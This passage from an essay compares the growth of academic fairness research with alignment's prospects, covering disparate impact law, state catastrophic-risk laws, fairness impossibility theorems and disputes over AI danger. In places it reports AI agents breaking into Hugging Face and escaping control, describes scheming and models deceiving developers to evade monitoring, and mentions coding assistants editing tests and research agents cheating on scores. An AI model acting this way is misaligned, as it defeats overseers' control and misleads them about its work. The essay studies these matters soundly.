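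Other borrowers are in a weaker position. They can ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the credit statute, and courts no longer have to defer to an agency on such questions. Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule itself. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others filed the first in May 2026, and *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced the second on 29 October. Patients and students have the least protection. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that individuals can't bring disparate impact claims under Title VI, so patients and students depended on the agencies that have now given up enforcing the disparate impact rules.

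NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong credit discrimination laws, and Maryland strengthened its fair housing law in May 2026. EU law prohibits "indirect discrimination", which is closely related to disparate impact, and US federal action does not affect that prohibition.

The reversal came too late to explain the growth of fairness research, but it may affect what happens next, mainly through the duty. Two fair-lending compliance firms, BLDS and SolasAI, are among those suing over the rule (Public Citizen, *Groups Sue CFPB to Block Dismantling of Fair and Affordable Credit Protections*). Their business depends on lenders having to check their models. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the June opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep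 testing for unintentional bias. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that traditional civil rights law is still one of the few tools for holding automated hiring to account. She chaired the EEOC when it began using the law this way.

Academics can keep using the public datasets whatever happens to federal enforcement, but graduates who hoped to work checking hiring models may find fewer jobs if enforcement weakens.

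### New laws on catastrophic risk

While the US government was withdrawing from disparate impact, several governments were writing the first laws on catastrophic risks from AI. More law is therefore relevant to alignment in late 2026 than two years earlier, when almost none was.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days |
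| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration is open | Nearly the same, but with 72 hours to report incidents |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties began in August 2025; the Act's timetable put enforcement a year later | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | Set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors |

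The two state laws share a definition of catastrophic risk (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model does so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human involvement, or evading the control of its developer or user.

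Evading control is close to what alignment researchers mean by a failure. The laws also count some less dramatic events as critical incidents, including a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows materially increased risk. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 came nowhere near causing 50 deaths, but it might fit this description, although lawyers could dispute what counts as "materially" increased risk.

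The law now defines at least part of alignment's subject, but researchers can't calculate whether a model meets the definition. A student with a dataset can apply the four-fifths formula in seconds, whereas nobody can download a table of models and calculate which ones carry a material risk of killing 50 people. A number may have been the most useful thing fairness researchers took from the law, and these laws don't give alignment researchers an equivalent.

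*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that EU law applies to more models and covers additional harms, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Some of these harms overlap with fairness, so a European company may have to consider both fairness and alignment in one risk assessment.

### How much the new duties demand

SB 53 applies its heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then do what they describe. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York will allow penalties of $3 million for repeat violations. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that the state set up an enforcement team on 17 November 2026.

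Neither state prescribes any particular test. A company largely chooses the standard it will have to meet, so it can limit its duty by writing an undemanding framework. Duke Power also chose its own tests, but a court could ask whether they were justified. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, legislators dropped provisions including annual independent audits when they replaced an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which starts in 2027 and, according to CSIS, requires developers to use third-party evaluators.

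The White House accord could have a similar effect, although it is voluntary and companies can leave if it becomes inconvenient. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to have safety teams and outside auditors in place by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. If the companies keep to the agreement, they will need people who can audit a frontier model, and universities could train them.

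The state laws may not last either. According to CSIS, a presidential order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House proposed a federal law that would override them. Congress may replace SB 53 before an academic article about it is published.

### Who gets to read the reports

Researchers can read the safety frameworks and the reports on new models that the state laws require. They can use these documents to compare companies' promises and to check whether a company tested for a given risk. But the companies write the documents themselves, may remove trade secrets and security details, and can satisfy the law with the sort of model documentation that many already published.

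The incident reports would be more valuable, but they don't reach academics. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that New York exempts them from its public records law. California's statute has a similar exemption. California's Office of Emergency Services will give the governor and legislature an anonymised annual report. Developers must also send that office quarterly summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries are also confidential, though they might describe the unreleased models that outsiders know least about.

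A professor who makes a request like ProPublica's about AI incidents in New York will get nothing.

There is a reason for secrecy here, since a detailed account of how agents broke into a company could help someone repeat the attack. But governments can share such information beyond officials without publishing everything. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can apply for internal data from the largest online platforms. The AI Act gives them no such right over AI models, but it provides for a panel of independent scientific experts, which could give a few academics some access to the evidence. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes a secure channel for passing the confidential reports between states. The channel would help regulators and could in principle also serve approved researchers.

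Universities may benefit more from the money that accompanies these laws. SB 53 calls for a public computing cluster, which could ease the hardware shortage if the state pays for it. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that New York's governor launched an AI research centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in funding. The RAISE Act also exempts universities' academic research from its duties, but this changes little because hardly any university could afford to train a model large enough for those duties to apply.

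### What law schools have to work with

Raghavan and Kim explain that most disparate impact law came from cases that civil rights groups and private individuals brought. Law professors could criticise the ruling in each case, and statisticians often worked as expert witnesses. The RAISE Act allows no private lawsuits, and in California only the attorney general can seek the penalties for breaking SB 53's main duties. With only a handful of companies covered and two state enforcers, these laws are unlikely to produce many rulings.

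California's suit against OpenAI could therefore matter more to legal scholars than either statute. The state filed it on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state claims that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Foreseeability and reasonable care are old questions in accident law, taught at every law school. A judge may have to decide what precautions a developer owes to strangers when it tests a model that can break into their computers, and would need technical experts to explain what OpenAI could have known.

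The suit might also reveal evidence that the reporting laws keep confidential. Each side can demand documents from the other, and some of these documents usually end up in the public court file. But OpenAI can ask the judge to seal trade secrets, and companies often settle before a trial. A settlement without published records would leave researchers with little more than METR's report and OpenAI's own.

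## Disagreement over measures and over the danger itself

California can sue OpenAI over the July attack without taking a view on whether AI will one day cause a catastrophe. Alignment researchers find that question harder to avoid, and it bears on the last condition in the fairness precedent, which was agreement that the problem was real.

Fairness researchers agreed that algorithms sometimes discriminate and that this is bad, but they never agreed on what fairness is, and they argued about how to measure it. This is a disagreement over measures. In a disagreement over the danger itself, one side doubts that the problem exists, or that it is likely enough to deserve much effort. A referee who prefers a different measure can still check a paper's calculations, but one who doubts the danger may see no reason for the paper.

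### Why two measures of fairness conflict

ProPublica judged COMPAS by its error rates. Northpointe judged it by its *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flagged people who really have the predicted outcome. *Predictive parity* requires this share to be the same in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, connect each measure of fairness with a point of view. A defendant who won't reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend, while a judge, who sees only the flag, wants it to mean the same thing for every defendant.

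Both demands are reasonable, but *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved that a model can't normally meet both. In a group of N people, the *base rate* p is the share who have the outcome, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

1. The model correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) people.
2. It wrongly flags (1 − p)N × FPR people.
3. By the definition of PPV, the number of wrong flags divided by the number of correct ones is (1 − PPV) / PPV.

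Dividing the second quantity by the first, setting the result equal to the third and solving for FPR gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are also the same for both. Their false positive rates can then match only if their base rates match or if no flag is ever wrong.

The hypothetical bank's model satisfies predictive parity exactly. The base rate is 50% in group A and 40% in group B, so the model's error rates had to differ between the groups. The table adds two other models the bank might want for group B.

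| | Group A | Group B, actual model | Group B with A's error rates | Group B, compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulters flagged | 40 of 50 | 24 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Repayers flagged | 10 of 50 | 6 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 40% | 20% | 22.5% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 10% | 20% | 17% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | 73% | 76% |

If the bank gives group B the same error rates as group A, only 73% of the flags in group B are correct. A loan officer who knew this would have reason to take those flags less seriously, and so treat the groups differently again.

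For COMPAS, the base rates, which count arrests rather than crimes, were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so p/(1 − p) was about 1.04 and 0.64. Even with equal predictive values and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. It was actually 1.9 times as high, because the predictive values and false negative rates also differed. Northpointe and ProPublica were each roughly right about their own measure, and no redesign of the score could have satisfied both.

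The choice of measure has consequences for defendants, and predictive parity does not prevent unequal sentences. Chouldechova considered a policy that adds one year to every flagged defendant's sentence. Among defendants who would not have been arrested again, Black defendants would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They required that a score of 70% mean a 70% chance in each group, and that people with the same outcome get the same average score whatever their group. These conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so a court can't avoid the conflict by replacing COMPAS with judges' own estimates.

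### Why the conflict produced papers

ProPublica published its story in May 2016, and Kleinberg and colleagues had their theorem by September. Two other groups were working on much the same problem. The theorem ruled out a model that everyone would call fair, which might have discouraged researchers. But it also gave them a precise statement with explicit assumptions, and they could write a new paper by changing any of them.

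One of the theorem's assumptions is that each measure must be exactly equal across groups. Bell and Bynum (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, showed that if small differences are allowed, many models can satisfy all three measures even when base rates differ moderately. In the last column of the bank's table, for example, each rate is within five points of group A's. The bank would still have to find such a model, which would need to be right about 81 people in group B instead of 78. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which the practical conflict was often smaller than the theorem implies.

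Another assumption is that base rates are fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let people change their behaviour in response to the consequences of a flag. In their approach, the bank could make those consequences harsher for group A than for group B until both groups defaulted at the same rate, and the conflict would disappear. But many people would also call it unfair for the same flag to have different consequences for different groups.

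Almost ten years after the original impossibility theorems, *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) still examined when another pair of measures conflict. According to Penn and Patty, the impossibility results moved the debate from which rule is best to which trade-off is acceptable. Researchers could contribute to this debate without agreeing on an answer.

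Some scholars reject the statistical approach. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that fairness measures conflict because researchers look at a single decision in isolation. He proposes reducing both the inequalities that produce different base rates and the harm to people whom a model judges unfavourably. If a high score brought a defendant help instead of jail, the gap in error rates would do less damage. Mitchell and colleagues give examples of such help, including paying for childcare and texting people reminders of court dates.

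Green also cites scholars who would replace the word "fairness" with "justice", "equity" or "reparation". These critics have serious objections to how the field works, but they agree that algorithms discriminate and think most fairness researchers underestimate the problem. The US government's retreat from disparate impact shows that some people dispute whether unequal outcomes are wrong in themselves, but that dispute had little influence on which papers researchers wrote.

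### Different catastrophes

Alignment researchers also disagree over measures, as their conflicting scores for refusals showed, and over the danger itself. Even those who expect a catastrophe have several threat models in mind, and these call for different research.

The most extreme argument about the danger concerns *superintelligence*, AI that greatly exceeds humans in every ability. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) present the case made by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation. They argue that AI will not stop at the human level, that superintelligent systems will probably pursue goals, that current methods will probably give them the wrong ones, and that a system pursuing the wrong goals with superior abilities would be lethal. As a precedent for rapid progress, they point out that within a year AI went from never winning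 a match against the best Go players to never losing one.

In another threat model, often called *scheming*, a model behaves well in training and tests because it expects to be watched, and acts on different goals once it has the opportunity. The model only has to be capable enough to recognise when people are checking, which doesn't require superintelligence.

A third possibility is that many fairly ordinary agents get out of control together, much as OpenAI's did in July but on a larger scale. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months.

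Franzen is more worried about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill other people. Alignment is only a partial remedy for this misuse. A model that refuses to help with a weapon reduces the danger, but one that faithfully does what its user intends is more useful to a dictator.

A method for detecting hidden goals would be valuable against scheming but almost useless against a dictator, so a referee can take one of these dangers seriously and still see no point in a paper about another.

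### Weak extrapolation

Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe extrapolate from present systems to future ones that nobody has observed. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects published objections to the scientific standing of claims about artificial general intelligence, including that researchers dispute what "intelligence" and "generality" mean. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades.

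The same doubt applies to the example of Go. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every result. Governing a country or running a laboratory has no comparable score to learn from.

Those who believe in the danger can now point to events such as Anthropic's discovery of exceptional hacking ability in its Mythos model and the escapes of OpenAI's agents over the summer, both listed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026). Like the July incident on its own, these events support the first steps of the argument for catastrophe much better than the last. But sceptics are also extrapolating when they cite the slow spread of electricity. It may be a poor guide to AI, because AI agents, unlike electricity, can search for ways around the people who deploy them.

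Individual estimates of the risk vary too much to settle how large it is. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, has called 10% a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, but Bensinger and colleagues also quote him as putting the existential threat above 50%. According to Franzen, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

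AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The answers are three years old, and researchers who already worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. Still, the answers suggest that concern about the danger was common but not universal. An author who submitted a paper about it could expect some referees to accept the premise and others to reject it.

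### Institutions and the pace of change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a more moderate position. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers.

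Kapoor and colleagues' argument about delays works best for effects that depend on adoption. A hospital has to decide to use a new drug, and its caution delays the drug's effects. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did not need anyone there to adopt them. An AI system that gains access without permission avoids many of these delays, but not all, because it still needs computers, money and often people's cooperation.

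Their practical conclusion is compatible with much alignment research. They want many defences against AI risks, including alignment, and think resilience is the most neglected. Hugging Face's ability to detect the intruders and rebuild its machines is an example of resilience. They would probably spend less on alignment than its supporters want, but they do not claim there is nothing to study.

### The distraction argument

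According to the distraction argument, work on future catastrophes takes money, talent and attention from people whom AI already harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls the result "deferred justice", in which equality has to wait until someone has dealt with a speculative risk. The argument can hold even if catastrophe is possible, as long as it is unlikely enough, or the research useless enough, that the resources would do more good elsewhere.

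*Whose Safety?* quotes Max Tegmark, cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". This is true, but the same reasoning would justify neglecting any present injustice for the sake of any risk of extinction, however small. It is persuasive only if there is some reason to think the risk is substantial and the research will reduce it.

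Supporters of alignment can also deny that the two subjects compete, since a donor who gives money to prevent extinction might not otherwise have given it to fairness research. But the subjects can still compete for a company's attention, because it can't give every risk top priority. *Whose Safety?* reports that most companies' frontier safety frameworks contain no threshold for racial or other discrimination, with Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions. This shows which harms the companies chose to cover, but not that they would have covered discrimination if nobody had been worried about catastrophe.

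Roytburg and Miller explain that engineers, in turn, find that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" often don't tell them what to change in a model. That is a reason for ethics researchers to be more specific, but it isn't evidence that present harms matter less.

### A field with narrow roots

*Whose Safety?* also relies on two critical accounts of where concern about catastrophe came from. Ahmed and colleagues (2023) describe AI safety as a community that developed mainly outside universities, with shared commitments and methods and overlapping sources of funding. Gebru and Torres (2024) trace its ideas to a group of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and argue that these movements continue the tradition of eugenics.

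An idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true, but it does affect how much agreement among its supporters counts as evidence. Whether a misaligned system can take over a company's servers doesn't depend on what the first people to worry about it believed. But ten researchers who read the same books, attended the same meetings and received money from the same funders provide weaker evidence by agreeing than ten who reached the same view independently. A university referee from another background therefore has good reason to ask for evidence instead of accepting what the community takes for granted.

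Researchers outside the community now share the concern. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who made their careers in mainstream academic AI, signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Some critics suspect a commercial motive behind warnings about AI. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. A commercial motive may well explain some of what executives say, but it is a poor explanation for the accusation made by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Franzen, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

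### What a referee can judge

Papers are harder to referee when researchers disagree about the danger itself than when they disagree about how to measure it. Suppose a paper presents a method that stops a model from hiding its goals. A referee who doubts that models have goals to hide may agree that the experiment works and still reject the paper as unimportant. An editor can't resolve that disagreement by asking for another experiment.

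Researchers rarely argue about this in print. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to classify about 3,500 papers on AI safety and AI ethics. Only 32 tried to discredit the other side, and 95.4% did not engage with it in any substantial way. Most authors evidently didn't need to settle the dispute to publish. But the collection mostly contains published work, so it can't show how many papers referees rejected because they doubted the danger.

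Referees who accept the danger may also disagree about what is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models judge research proposals, which first required measuring how far people agree. Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write proposals for experiments in AI safety. Experienced safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that the researchers had made with strong confidence, which left 92 pairs in which one proposal was preferred. They estimated that human researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The AI model Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the figures for the researchers and the model could each easily be off by eight to ten points.

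The 77% figure shows that experienced safety researchers share some sense of what makes a good proposal. It also shows considerable disagreement, since discussion and filtering had already removed many of the hardest cases. Agreement on a random pair of proposals would presumably be lower. The researchers all worked in the field, so the study doesn't show whether an outside referee who rejects the threat model would agree with them. Nobody carried out the preferred proposals, so it is also unknown whether they would have led to better research.

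Other fields have similar disagreements. In 2014 the organisers of NIPS, the main machine learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on roughly a quarter of them. The comparison is loose, since accepting a paper differs from choosing between two proposals. But machine learning grew enormously with this review system, so disagreement of this size among insiders probably wouldn't stop alignment from becoming an academic subject.

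### Research without a threat model

Academics can dispute the threat model and still take up methods that are useful for alignment. Interpretability is the clearest example. A hospital may want to know why a model recommended an operation, an engineer may want to find the cause of a bug, and a scientist may be curious about how a network stores facts. None of them needs to believe that AI could escape human control. A referee wouldn't need to believe it either to accept the finding that a single internal pattern largely controls a model's refusals.

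Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance in both safety and ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller compare the supervision of highly capable systems with older research on accountability, since both concern how people can reliably oversee something complex. A coding assistant that edits the tests it is meant to pass is a nuisance to any company that pays for it, so a professor can study the problem as ordinary software engineering.

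Some alignment research is much harder to justify this way. Experiments on whether a model would wait until supervision was weak before acting on a hidden goal make little sense to someone who thinks the scenario is absurd, and little ordinary software depends on a theory of how to control a superintelligence. Disagreement over the threat model therefore affects which parts of alignment universities study more than whether they study it at all.

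The parts they take up may not be the most useful. In a discussion that Braun (2026) started in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, a commenter called Buck argued that trying to work out the internal mechanisms of models had probably been bad for AI safety, because the people doing it could have done something more valuable. This is one person's opinion, and Anthropic has used such methods to find signs that a model recognises tests, which is evidence against it. Braun complained that jobs and funding already discourage safety researchers from attempting ambitious problems. Academic hiring could easily make this worse, because a young researcher needs papers that most referees will accept, including those who doubt the danger.

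## Advantages alignment has that fairness lacked

Companies want models that do what users ask, so a young alignment researcher can offer them something useful even if she can't convince a referee that AI might escape human control. Fairness researchers seldom had such an easy case to make to business. Alignment also has new sources of funding, and AI systems can now do some of the research. If these advantages are large, universities will take up alignment more than the fairness precedent suggests.

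### What companies will pay for

After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text. If a user types a question, it may reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers then train it on examples and ratings of good answers until it follows instructions. This is alignment in the ordinary sense. Few customers would pay for a chatbot without it, or keep paying for a coding assistant that edits the tests its code is supposed to pass.

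It was often harder to persuade companies to adopt fairness corrections. The hypothetical bank's crude correction, for example, meant lending to more people who would default. A correction could also embarrass a company in public. As the Associated Press recounted in *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* (2025), Google tried to stop its Gemini image generator from favouring men and lighter-skinned faces, but overcompensated. In early 2024, users who asked for America's founding fathers got men who appeared to be Black, Asian and Native American. Google apologised and temporarily withdrew the feature. A year later, a committee of the US House of Representatives subpoenaed Google and 14 other technology companies, partly about their efforts to make AI less biased.

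Fairness had less commercial demand than alignment has, but it always had some where bias made a product worse. Google adopted a skin tone scale designed by the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk, which improved how its image tools portrayed darker skin. Monk told the Associated Press that consumers responded very well. He called Google's wish for products that work in every country "DEI-immune", meaning safe from the political campaign against diversity, equity and inclusion.

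The demand for alignment has limits too. Customers punish the failures they notice, but they may reward sycophancy, because people who enjoy flattery rarely complain about it. Hardly anyone will stop buying a model because it might pursue hidden goals in some future situation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. The paper found measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", and companies typically described open research directions instead.

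These scores rate what companies have written down, so they may understate what companies do. The low scores on loss of control could also mean that nobody knows how to prevent it, rather than that nobody will pay for the work. But we would expect low scores there if there were demand only for alignment work that improves products.

Companies do put some money into the rest. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a British fund for outside alignment research. In the UK government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI's Mia Glaese said that the hardest problems need independent teams testing different assumptions. The gift is about 3% of the size of OpenAI's $250 million initiative for science in general. Lawsuits could increase this spending. California is now suing over the July break-in at Hugging Face, even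 though most of OpenAI's customers never noticed it.

Demand from companies doesn't automatically benefit universities. A company can do the profitable research itself, with better access to its own models, and keep the results. Academics have more to contribute on the problems that companies neglect, and they mostly need grants to work on those.

### Grants for the two fields

Three programmes allow a rough comparison. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research, ran two of them.

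| Programme | Awards | Total | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF and Amazon, fairness in AI | 2020 to 2022 | About $20 million planned | All 13 awards in 2022 went to universities |
| NSF, safe learning-enabled systems | 2023 | $10.9 million | Universities led all 11 projects |
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | First 60 in February 2026 | £27 million (about $36 million) | Universities, non-profits and companies could apply |

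NSF and Amazon each planned to pay about half of the total for their joint fairness research, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about risks from advanced AI, contributed $5 million for research on safe systems.

The Alignment Project is nearly twice the size of the fairness programme, but its average grant is smaller, at about £450,000 ($600,000) against roughly $730,000 for the fairness awards of 2022. These figures exclude the money that fairness received from foundations and companies from its first conference onward. They also exclude the computing resources that the Alignment Project offers from Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Alignment probably has more money now than fairness had at a similar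 stage, but these figures don't show an overwhelming advantage.

Funding may also matter less than it seems. NSF and Amazon launched their fairness programme in 2019, a year after the first FAT* conference, so the programme can't have started the field's growth.

Researchers can also use a grant programme to fund the work they already do. In NSF's list of safe-systems projects, most concern robots, vehicles, power grids or the general theory of safe learning. Only two are clearly about generative AI, and one of those also aims to prevent discrimination. These are worthwhile subjects, but a university could take all $10.9 million without hiring anyone who studies whether a language model deceives its overseers.

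The Alignment Project is more focused, and it has attracted people from other disciplines. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK AI Security Institute describes a project, led by economists at Yale and MIT, that will apply the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI systems, including by choosing what a system remembers. Another project, at Stanford, will test a training method whose outcomes should be easier to predict. The law drew legal scholars into fairness, and grants could do something similar for alignment. The institute received over 800 applications from 466 institutions and funded 60, so interest far exceeded the money available. It did not report the universities' share, and one of the three projects it highlighted belongs to LawZero, a non-profit.

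None of this funding is permanent. NSF has archived both its fairness and safe-systems programmes. When the UK institute announced its first grants, it promised another round in the summer. It later wrote on the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A department can use a grant like this to support a doctoral student, but it would be unwise to create a professorship that depends on one.

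### Cuts to fairness research

In the United States, alignment's funding advantage may grow because fairness is losing support. NSF (2025) announced on 18 April that research whose impact was limited to groups defined by protected characteristics no longer matched its priorities. It terminated grants on subjects including diversity, equity and inclusion, and refused to consider appeals. It still allowed research on protected characteristics that were "intrinsic to the research question", which might include some work on fairness.

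Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* reports that NSF cut more than 380 grants in this first round. One had paid a computer scientist to study how AI could reduce bias in medical information. The article doesn't name the grant, but the description fits a University of Connecticut project. NSF and Amazon had awarded that project $392,994, according to Healthcare IT News' *NSF and Amazon award $1M for healthcare AI integrity*.

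*Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) reports that NSF rescinded two grants for GenderMag, a project on inclusive software, weeks after approving the project's latest annual report. It also describes researchers who changed direction so that they could keep supporting their students and publishing. These changes may do more lasting harm than the lost money, because students trained in another subject seldom come back.

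*NSF Continues Grant Terminations*, from the American Educational Research Association, reports that Democrats on the House science committee wrote to NSF's leaders on 8 May 2025 to question the agency's grant terminations and call for an appeals process. A federal court ordered NSF to reinstate some awards that June. A year later, Scott (2026) reported in *NSF grant data update* that $762 million remained unspent in grants that were still terminated, across all fields.

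Alignment researchers can't count on being spared. The Associated Press found that in 2025 the Commerce Department's standards agency deleted both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from an appeal for outside collaborators. General cuts to science also affect both subjects. Ross (2026) reports in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* that the number of new NSF grants has fallen very low, and that the agency suspended 18 grants at Berkeley in April 2026 over claims about foreign funding.

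Alignment researchers can present their work as a matter of national security, which is much harder for fairness researchers. According to Granted AI, a grants website, NSF and the military research agency DARPA plan a forum that would fund university work on interpretability, control and robustness, with grants of roughly $750,000 to $3 million. If the plan goes ahead, one of those grants could be several times the average fairness award of 2022.

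### AI systems as research staff

Grants mostly pay for people, and some alignment research now needs fewer of them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner set teams of five AI agents to work on one alignment failure at a time. Each agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, repeats the same cycle:

1. It reads a survey of earlier research and the results of the other agents.
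2. It chooses a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A separate AI monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
4. The agent trains a small open model for about 30 minutes on one data-centre chip.
5. A separate evaluator scores the model, and the agent posts the result for the whole team.

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

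share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The evaluator measures how much of the gap to 100% a method closes on each of three to five benchmarks, so raising a model from 60% to 80% closes half the gap. It combines these results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33%. This stops an agent from succeeding by excelling at only one test.

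An agent costs about $4 an hour, so a team of five running for the full 48 hours would cost $960, plus the hardware. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for one eight-hour idea. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea in 6.4 hours. That comparison favors the agents, because they could learn from failed attempts and the humans could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which were bound to score well by chance. Even so, a doctoral student with one small grant could test more ideas in a weekend than a university group could once test in a year.

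The student's own ideas may add little. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets did about equally well. The researchers suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks and then refine the agents' best methods. Universities could do this well, since building a good benchmark takes time and judgement but doesn't require access to a frontier model. Building benchmarks is less glamorous than inventing methods. But once a weekend of computing can produce a new method, publishing one may not help a young researcher's career much.

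Agents can improve only what someone has measured. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no benchmarks, and that some failures may appear only when a model works for days, which makes each experiment slow and expensive. The agents also need supervision, because they cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

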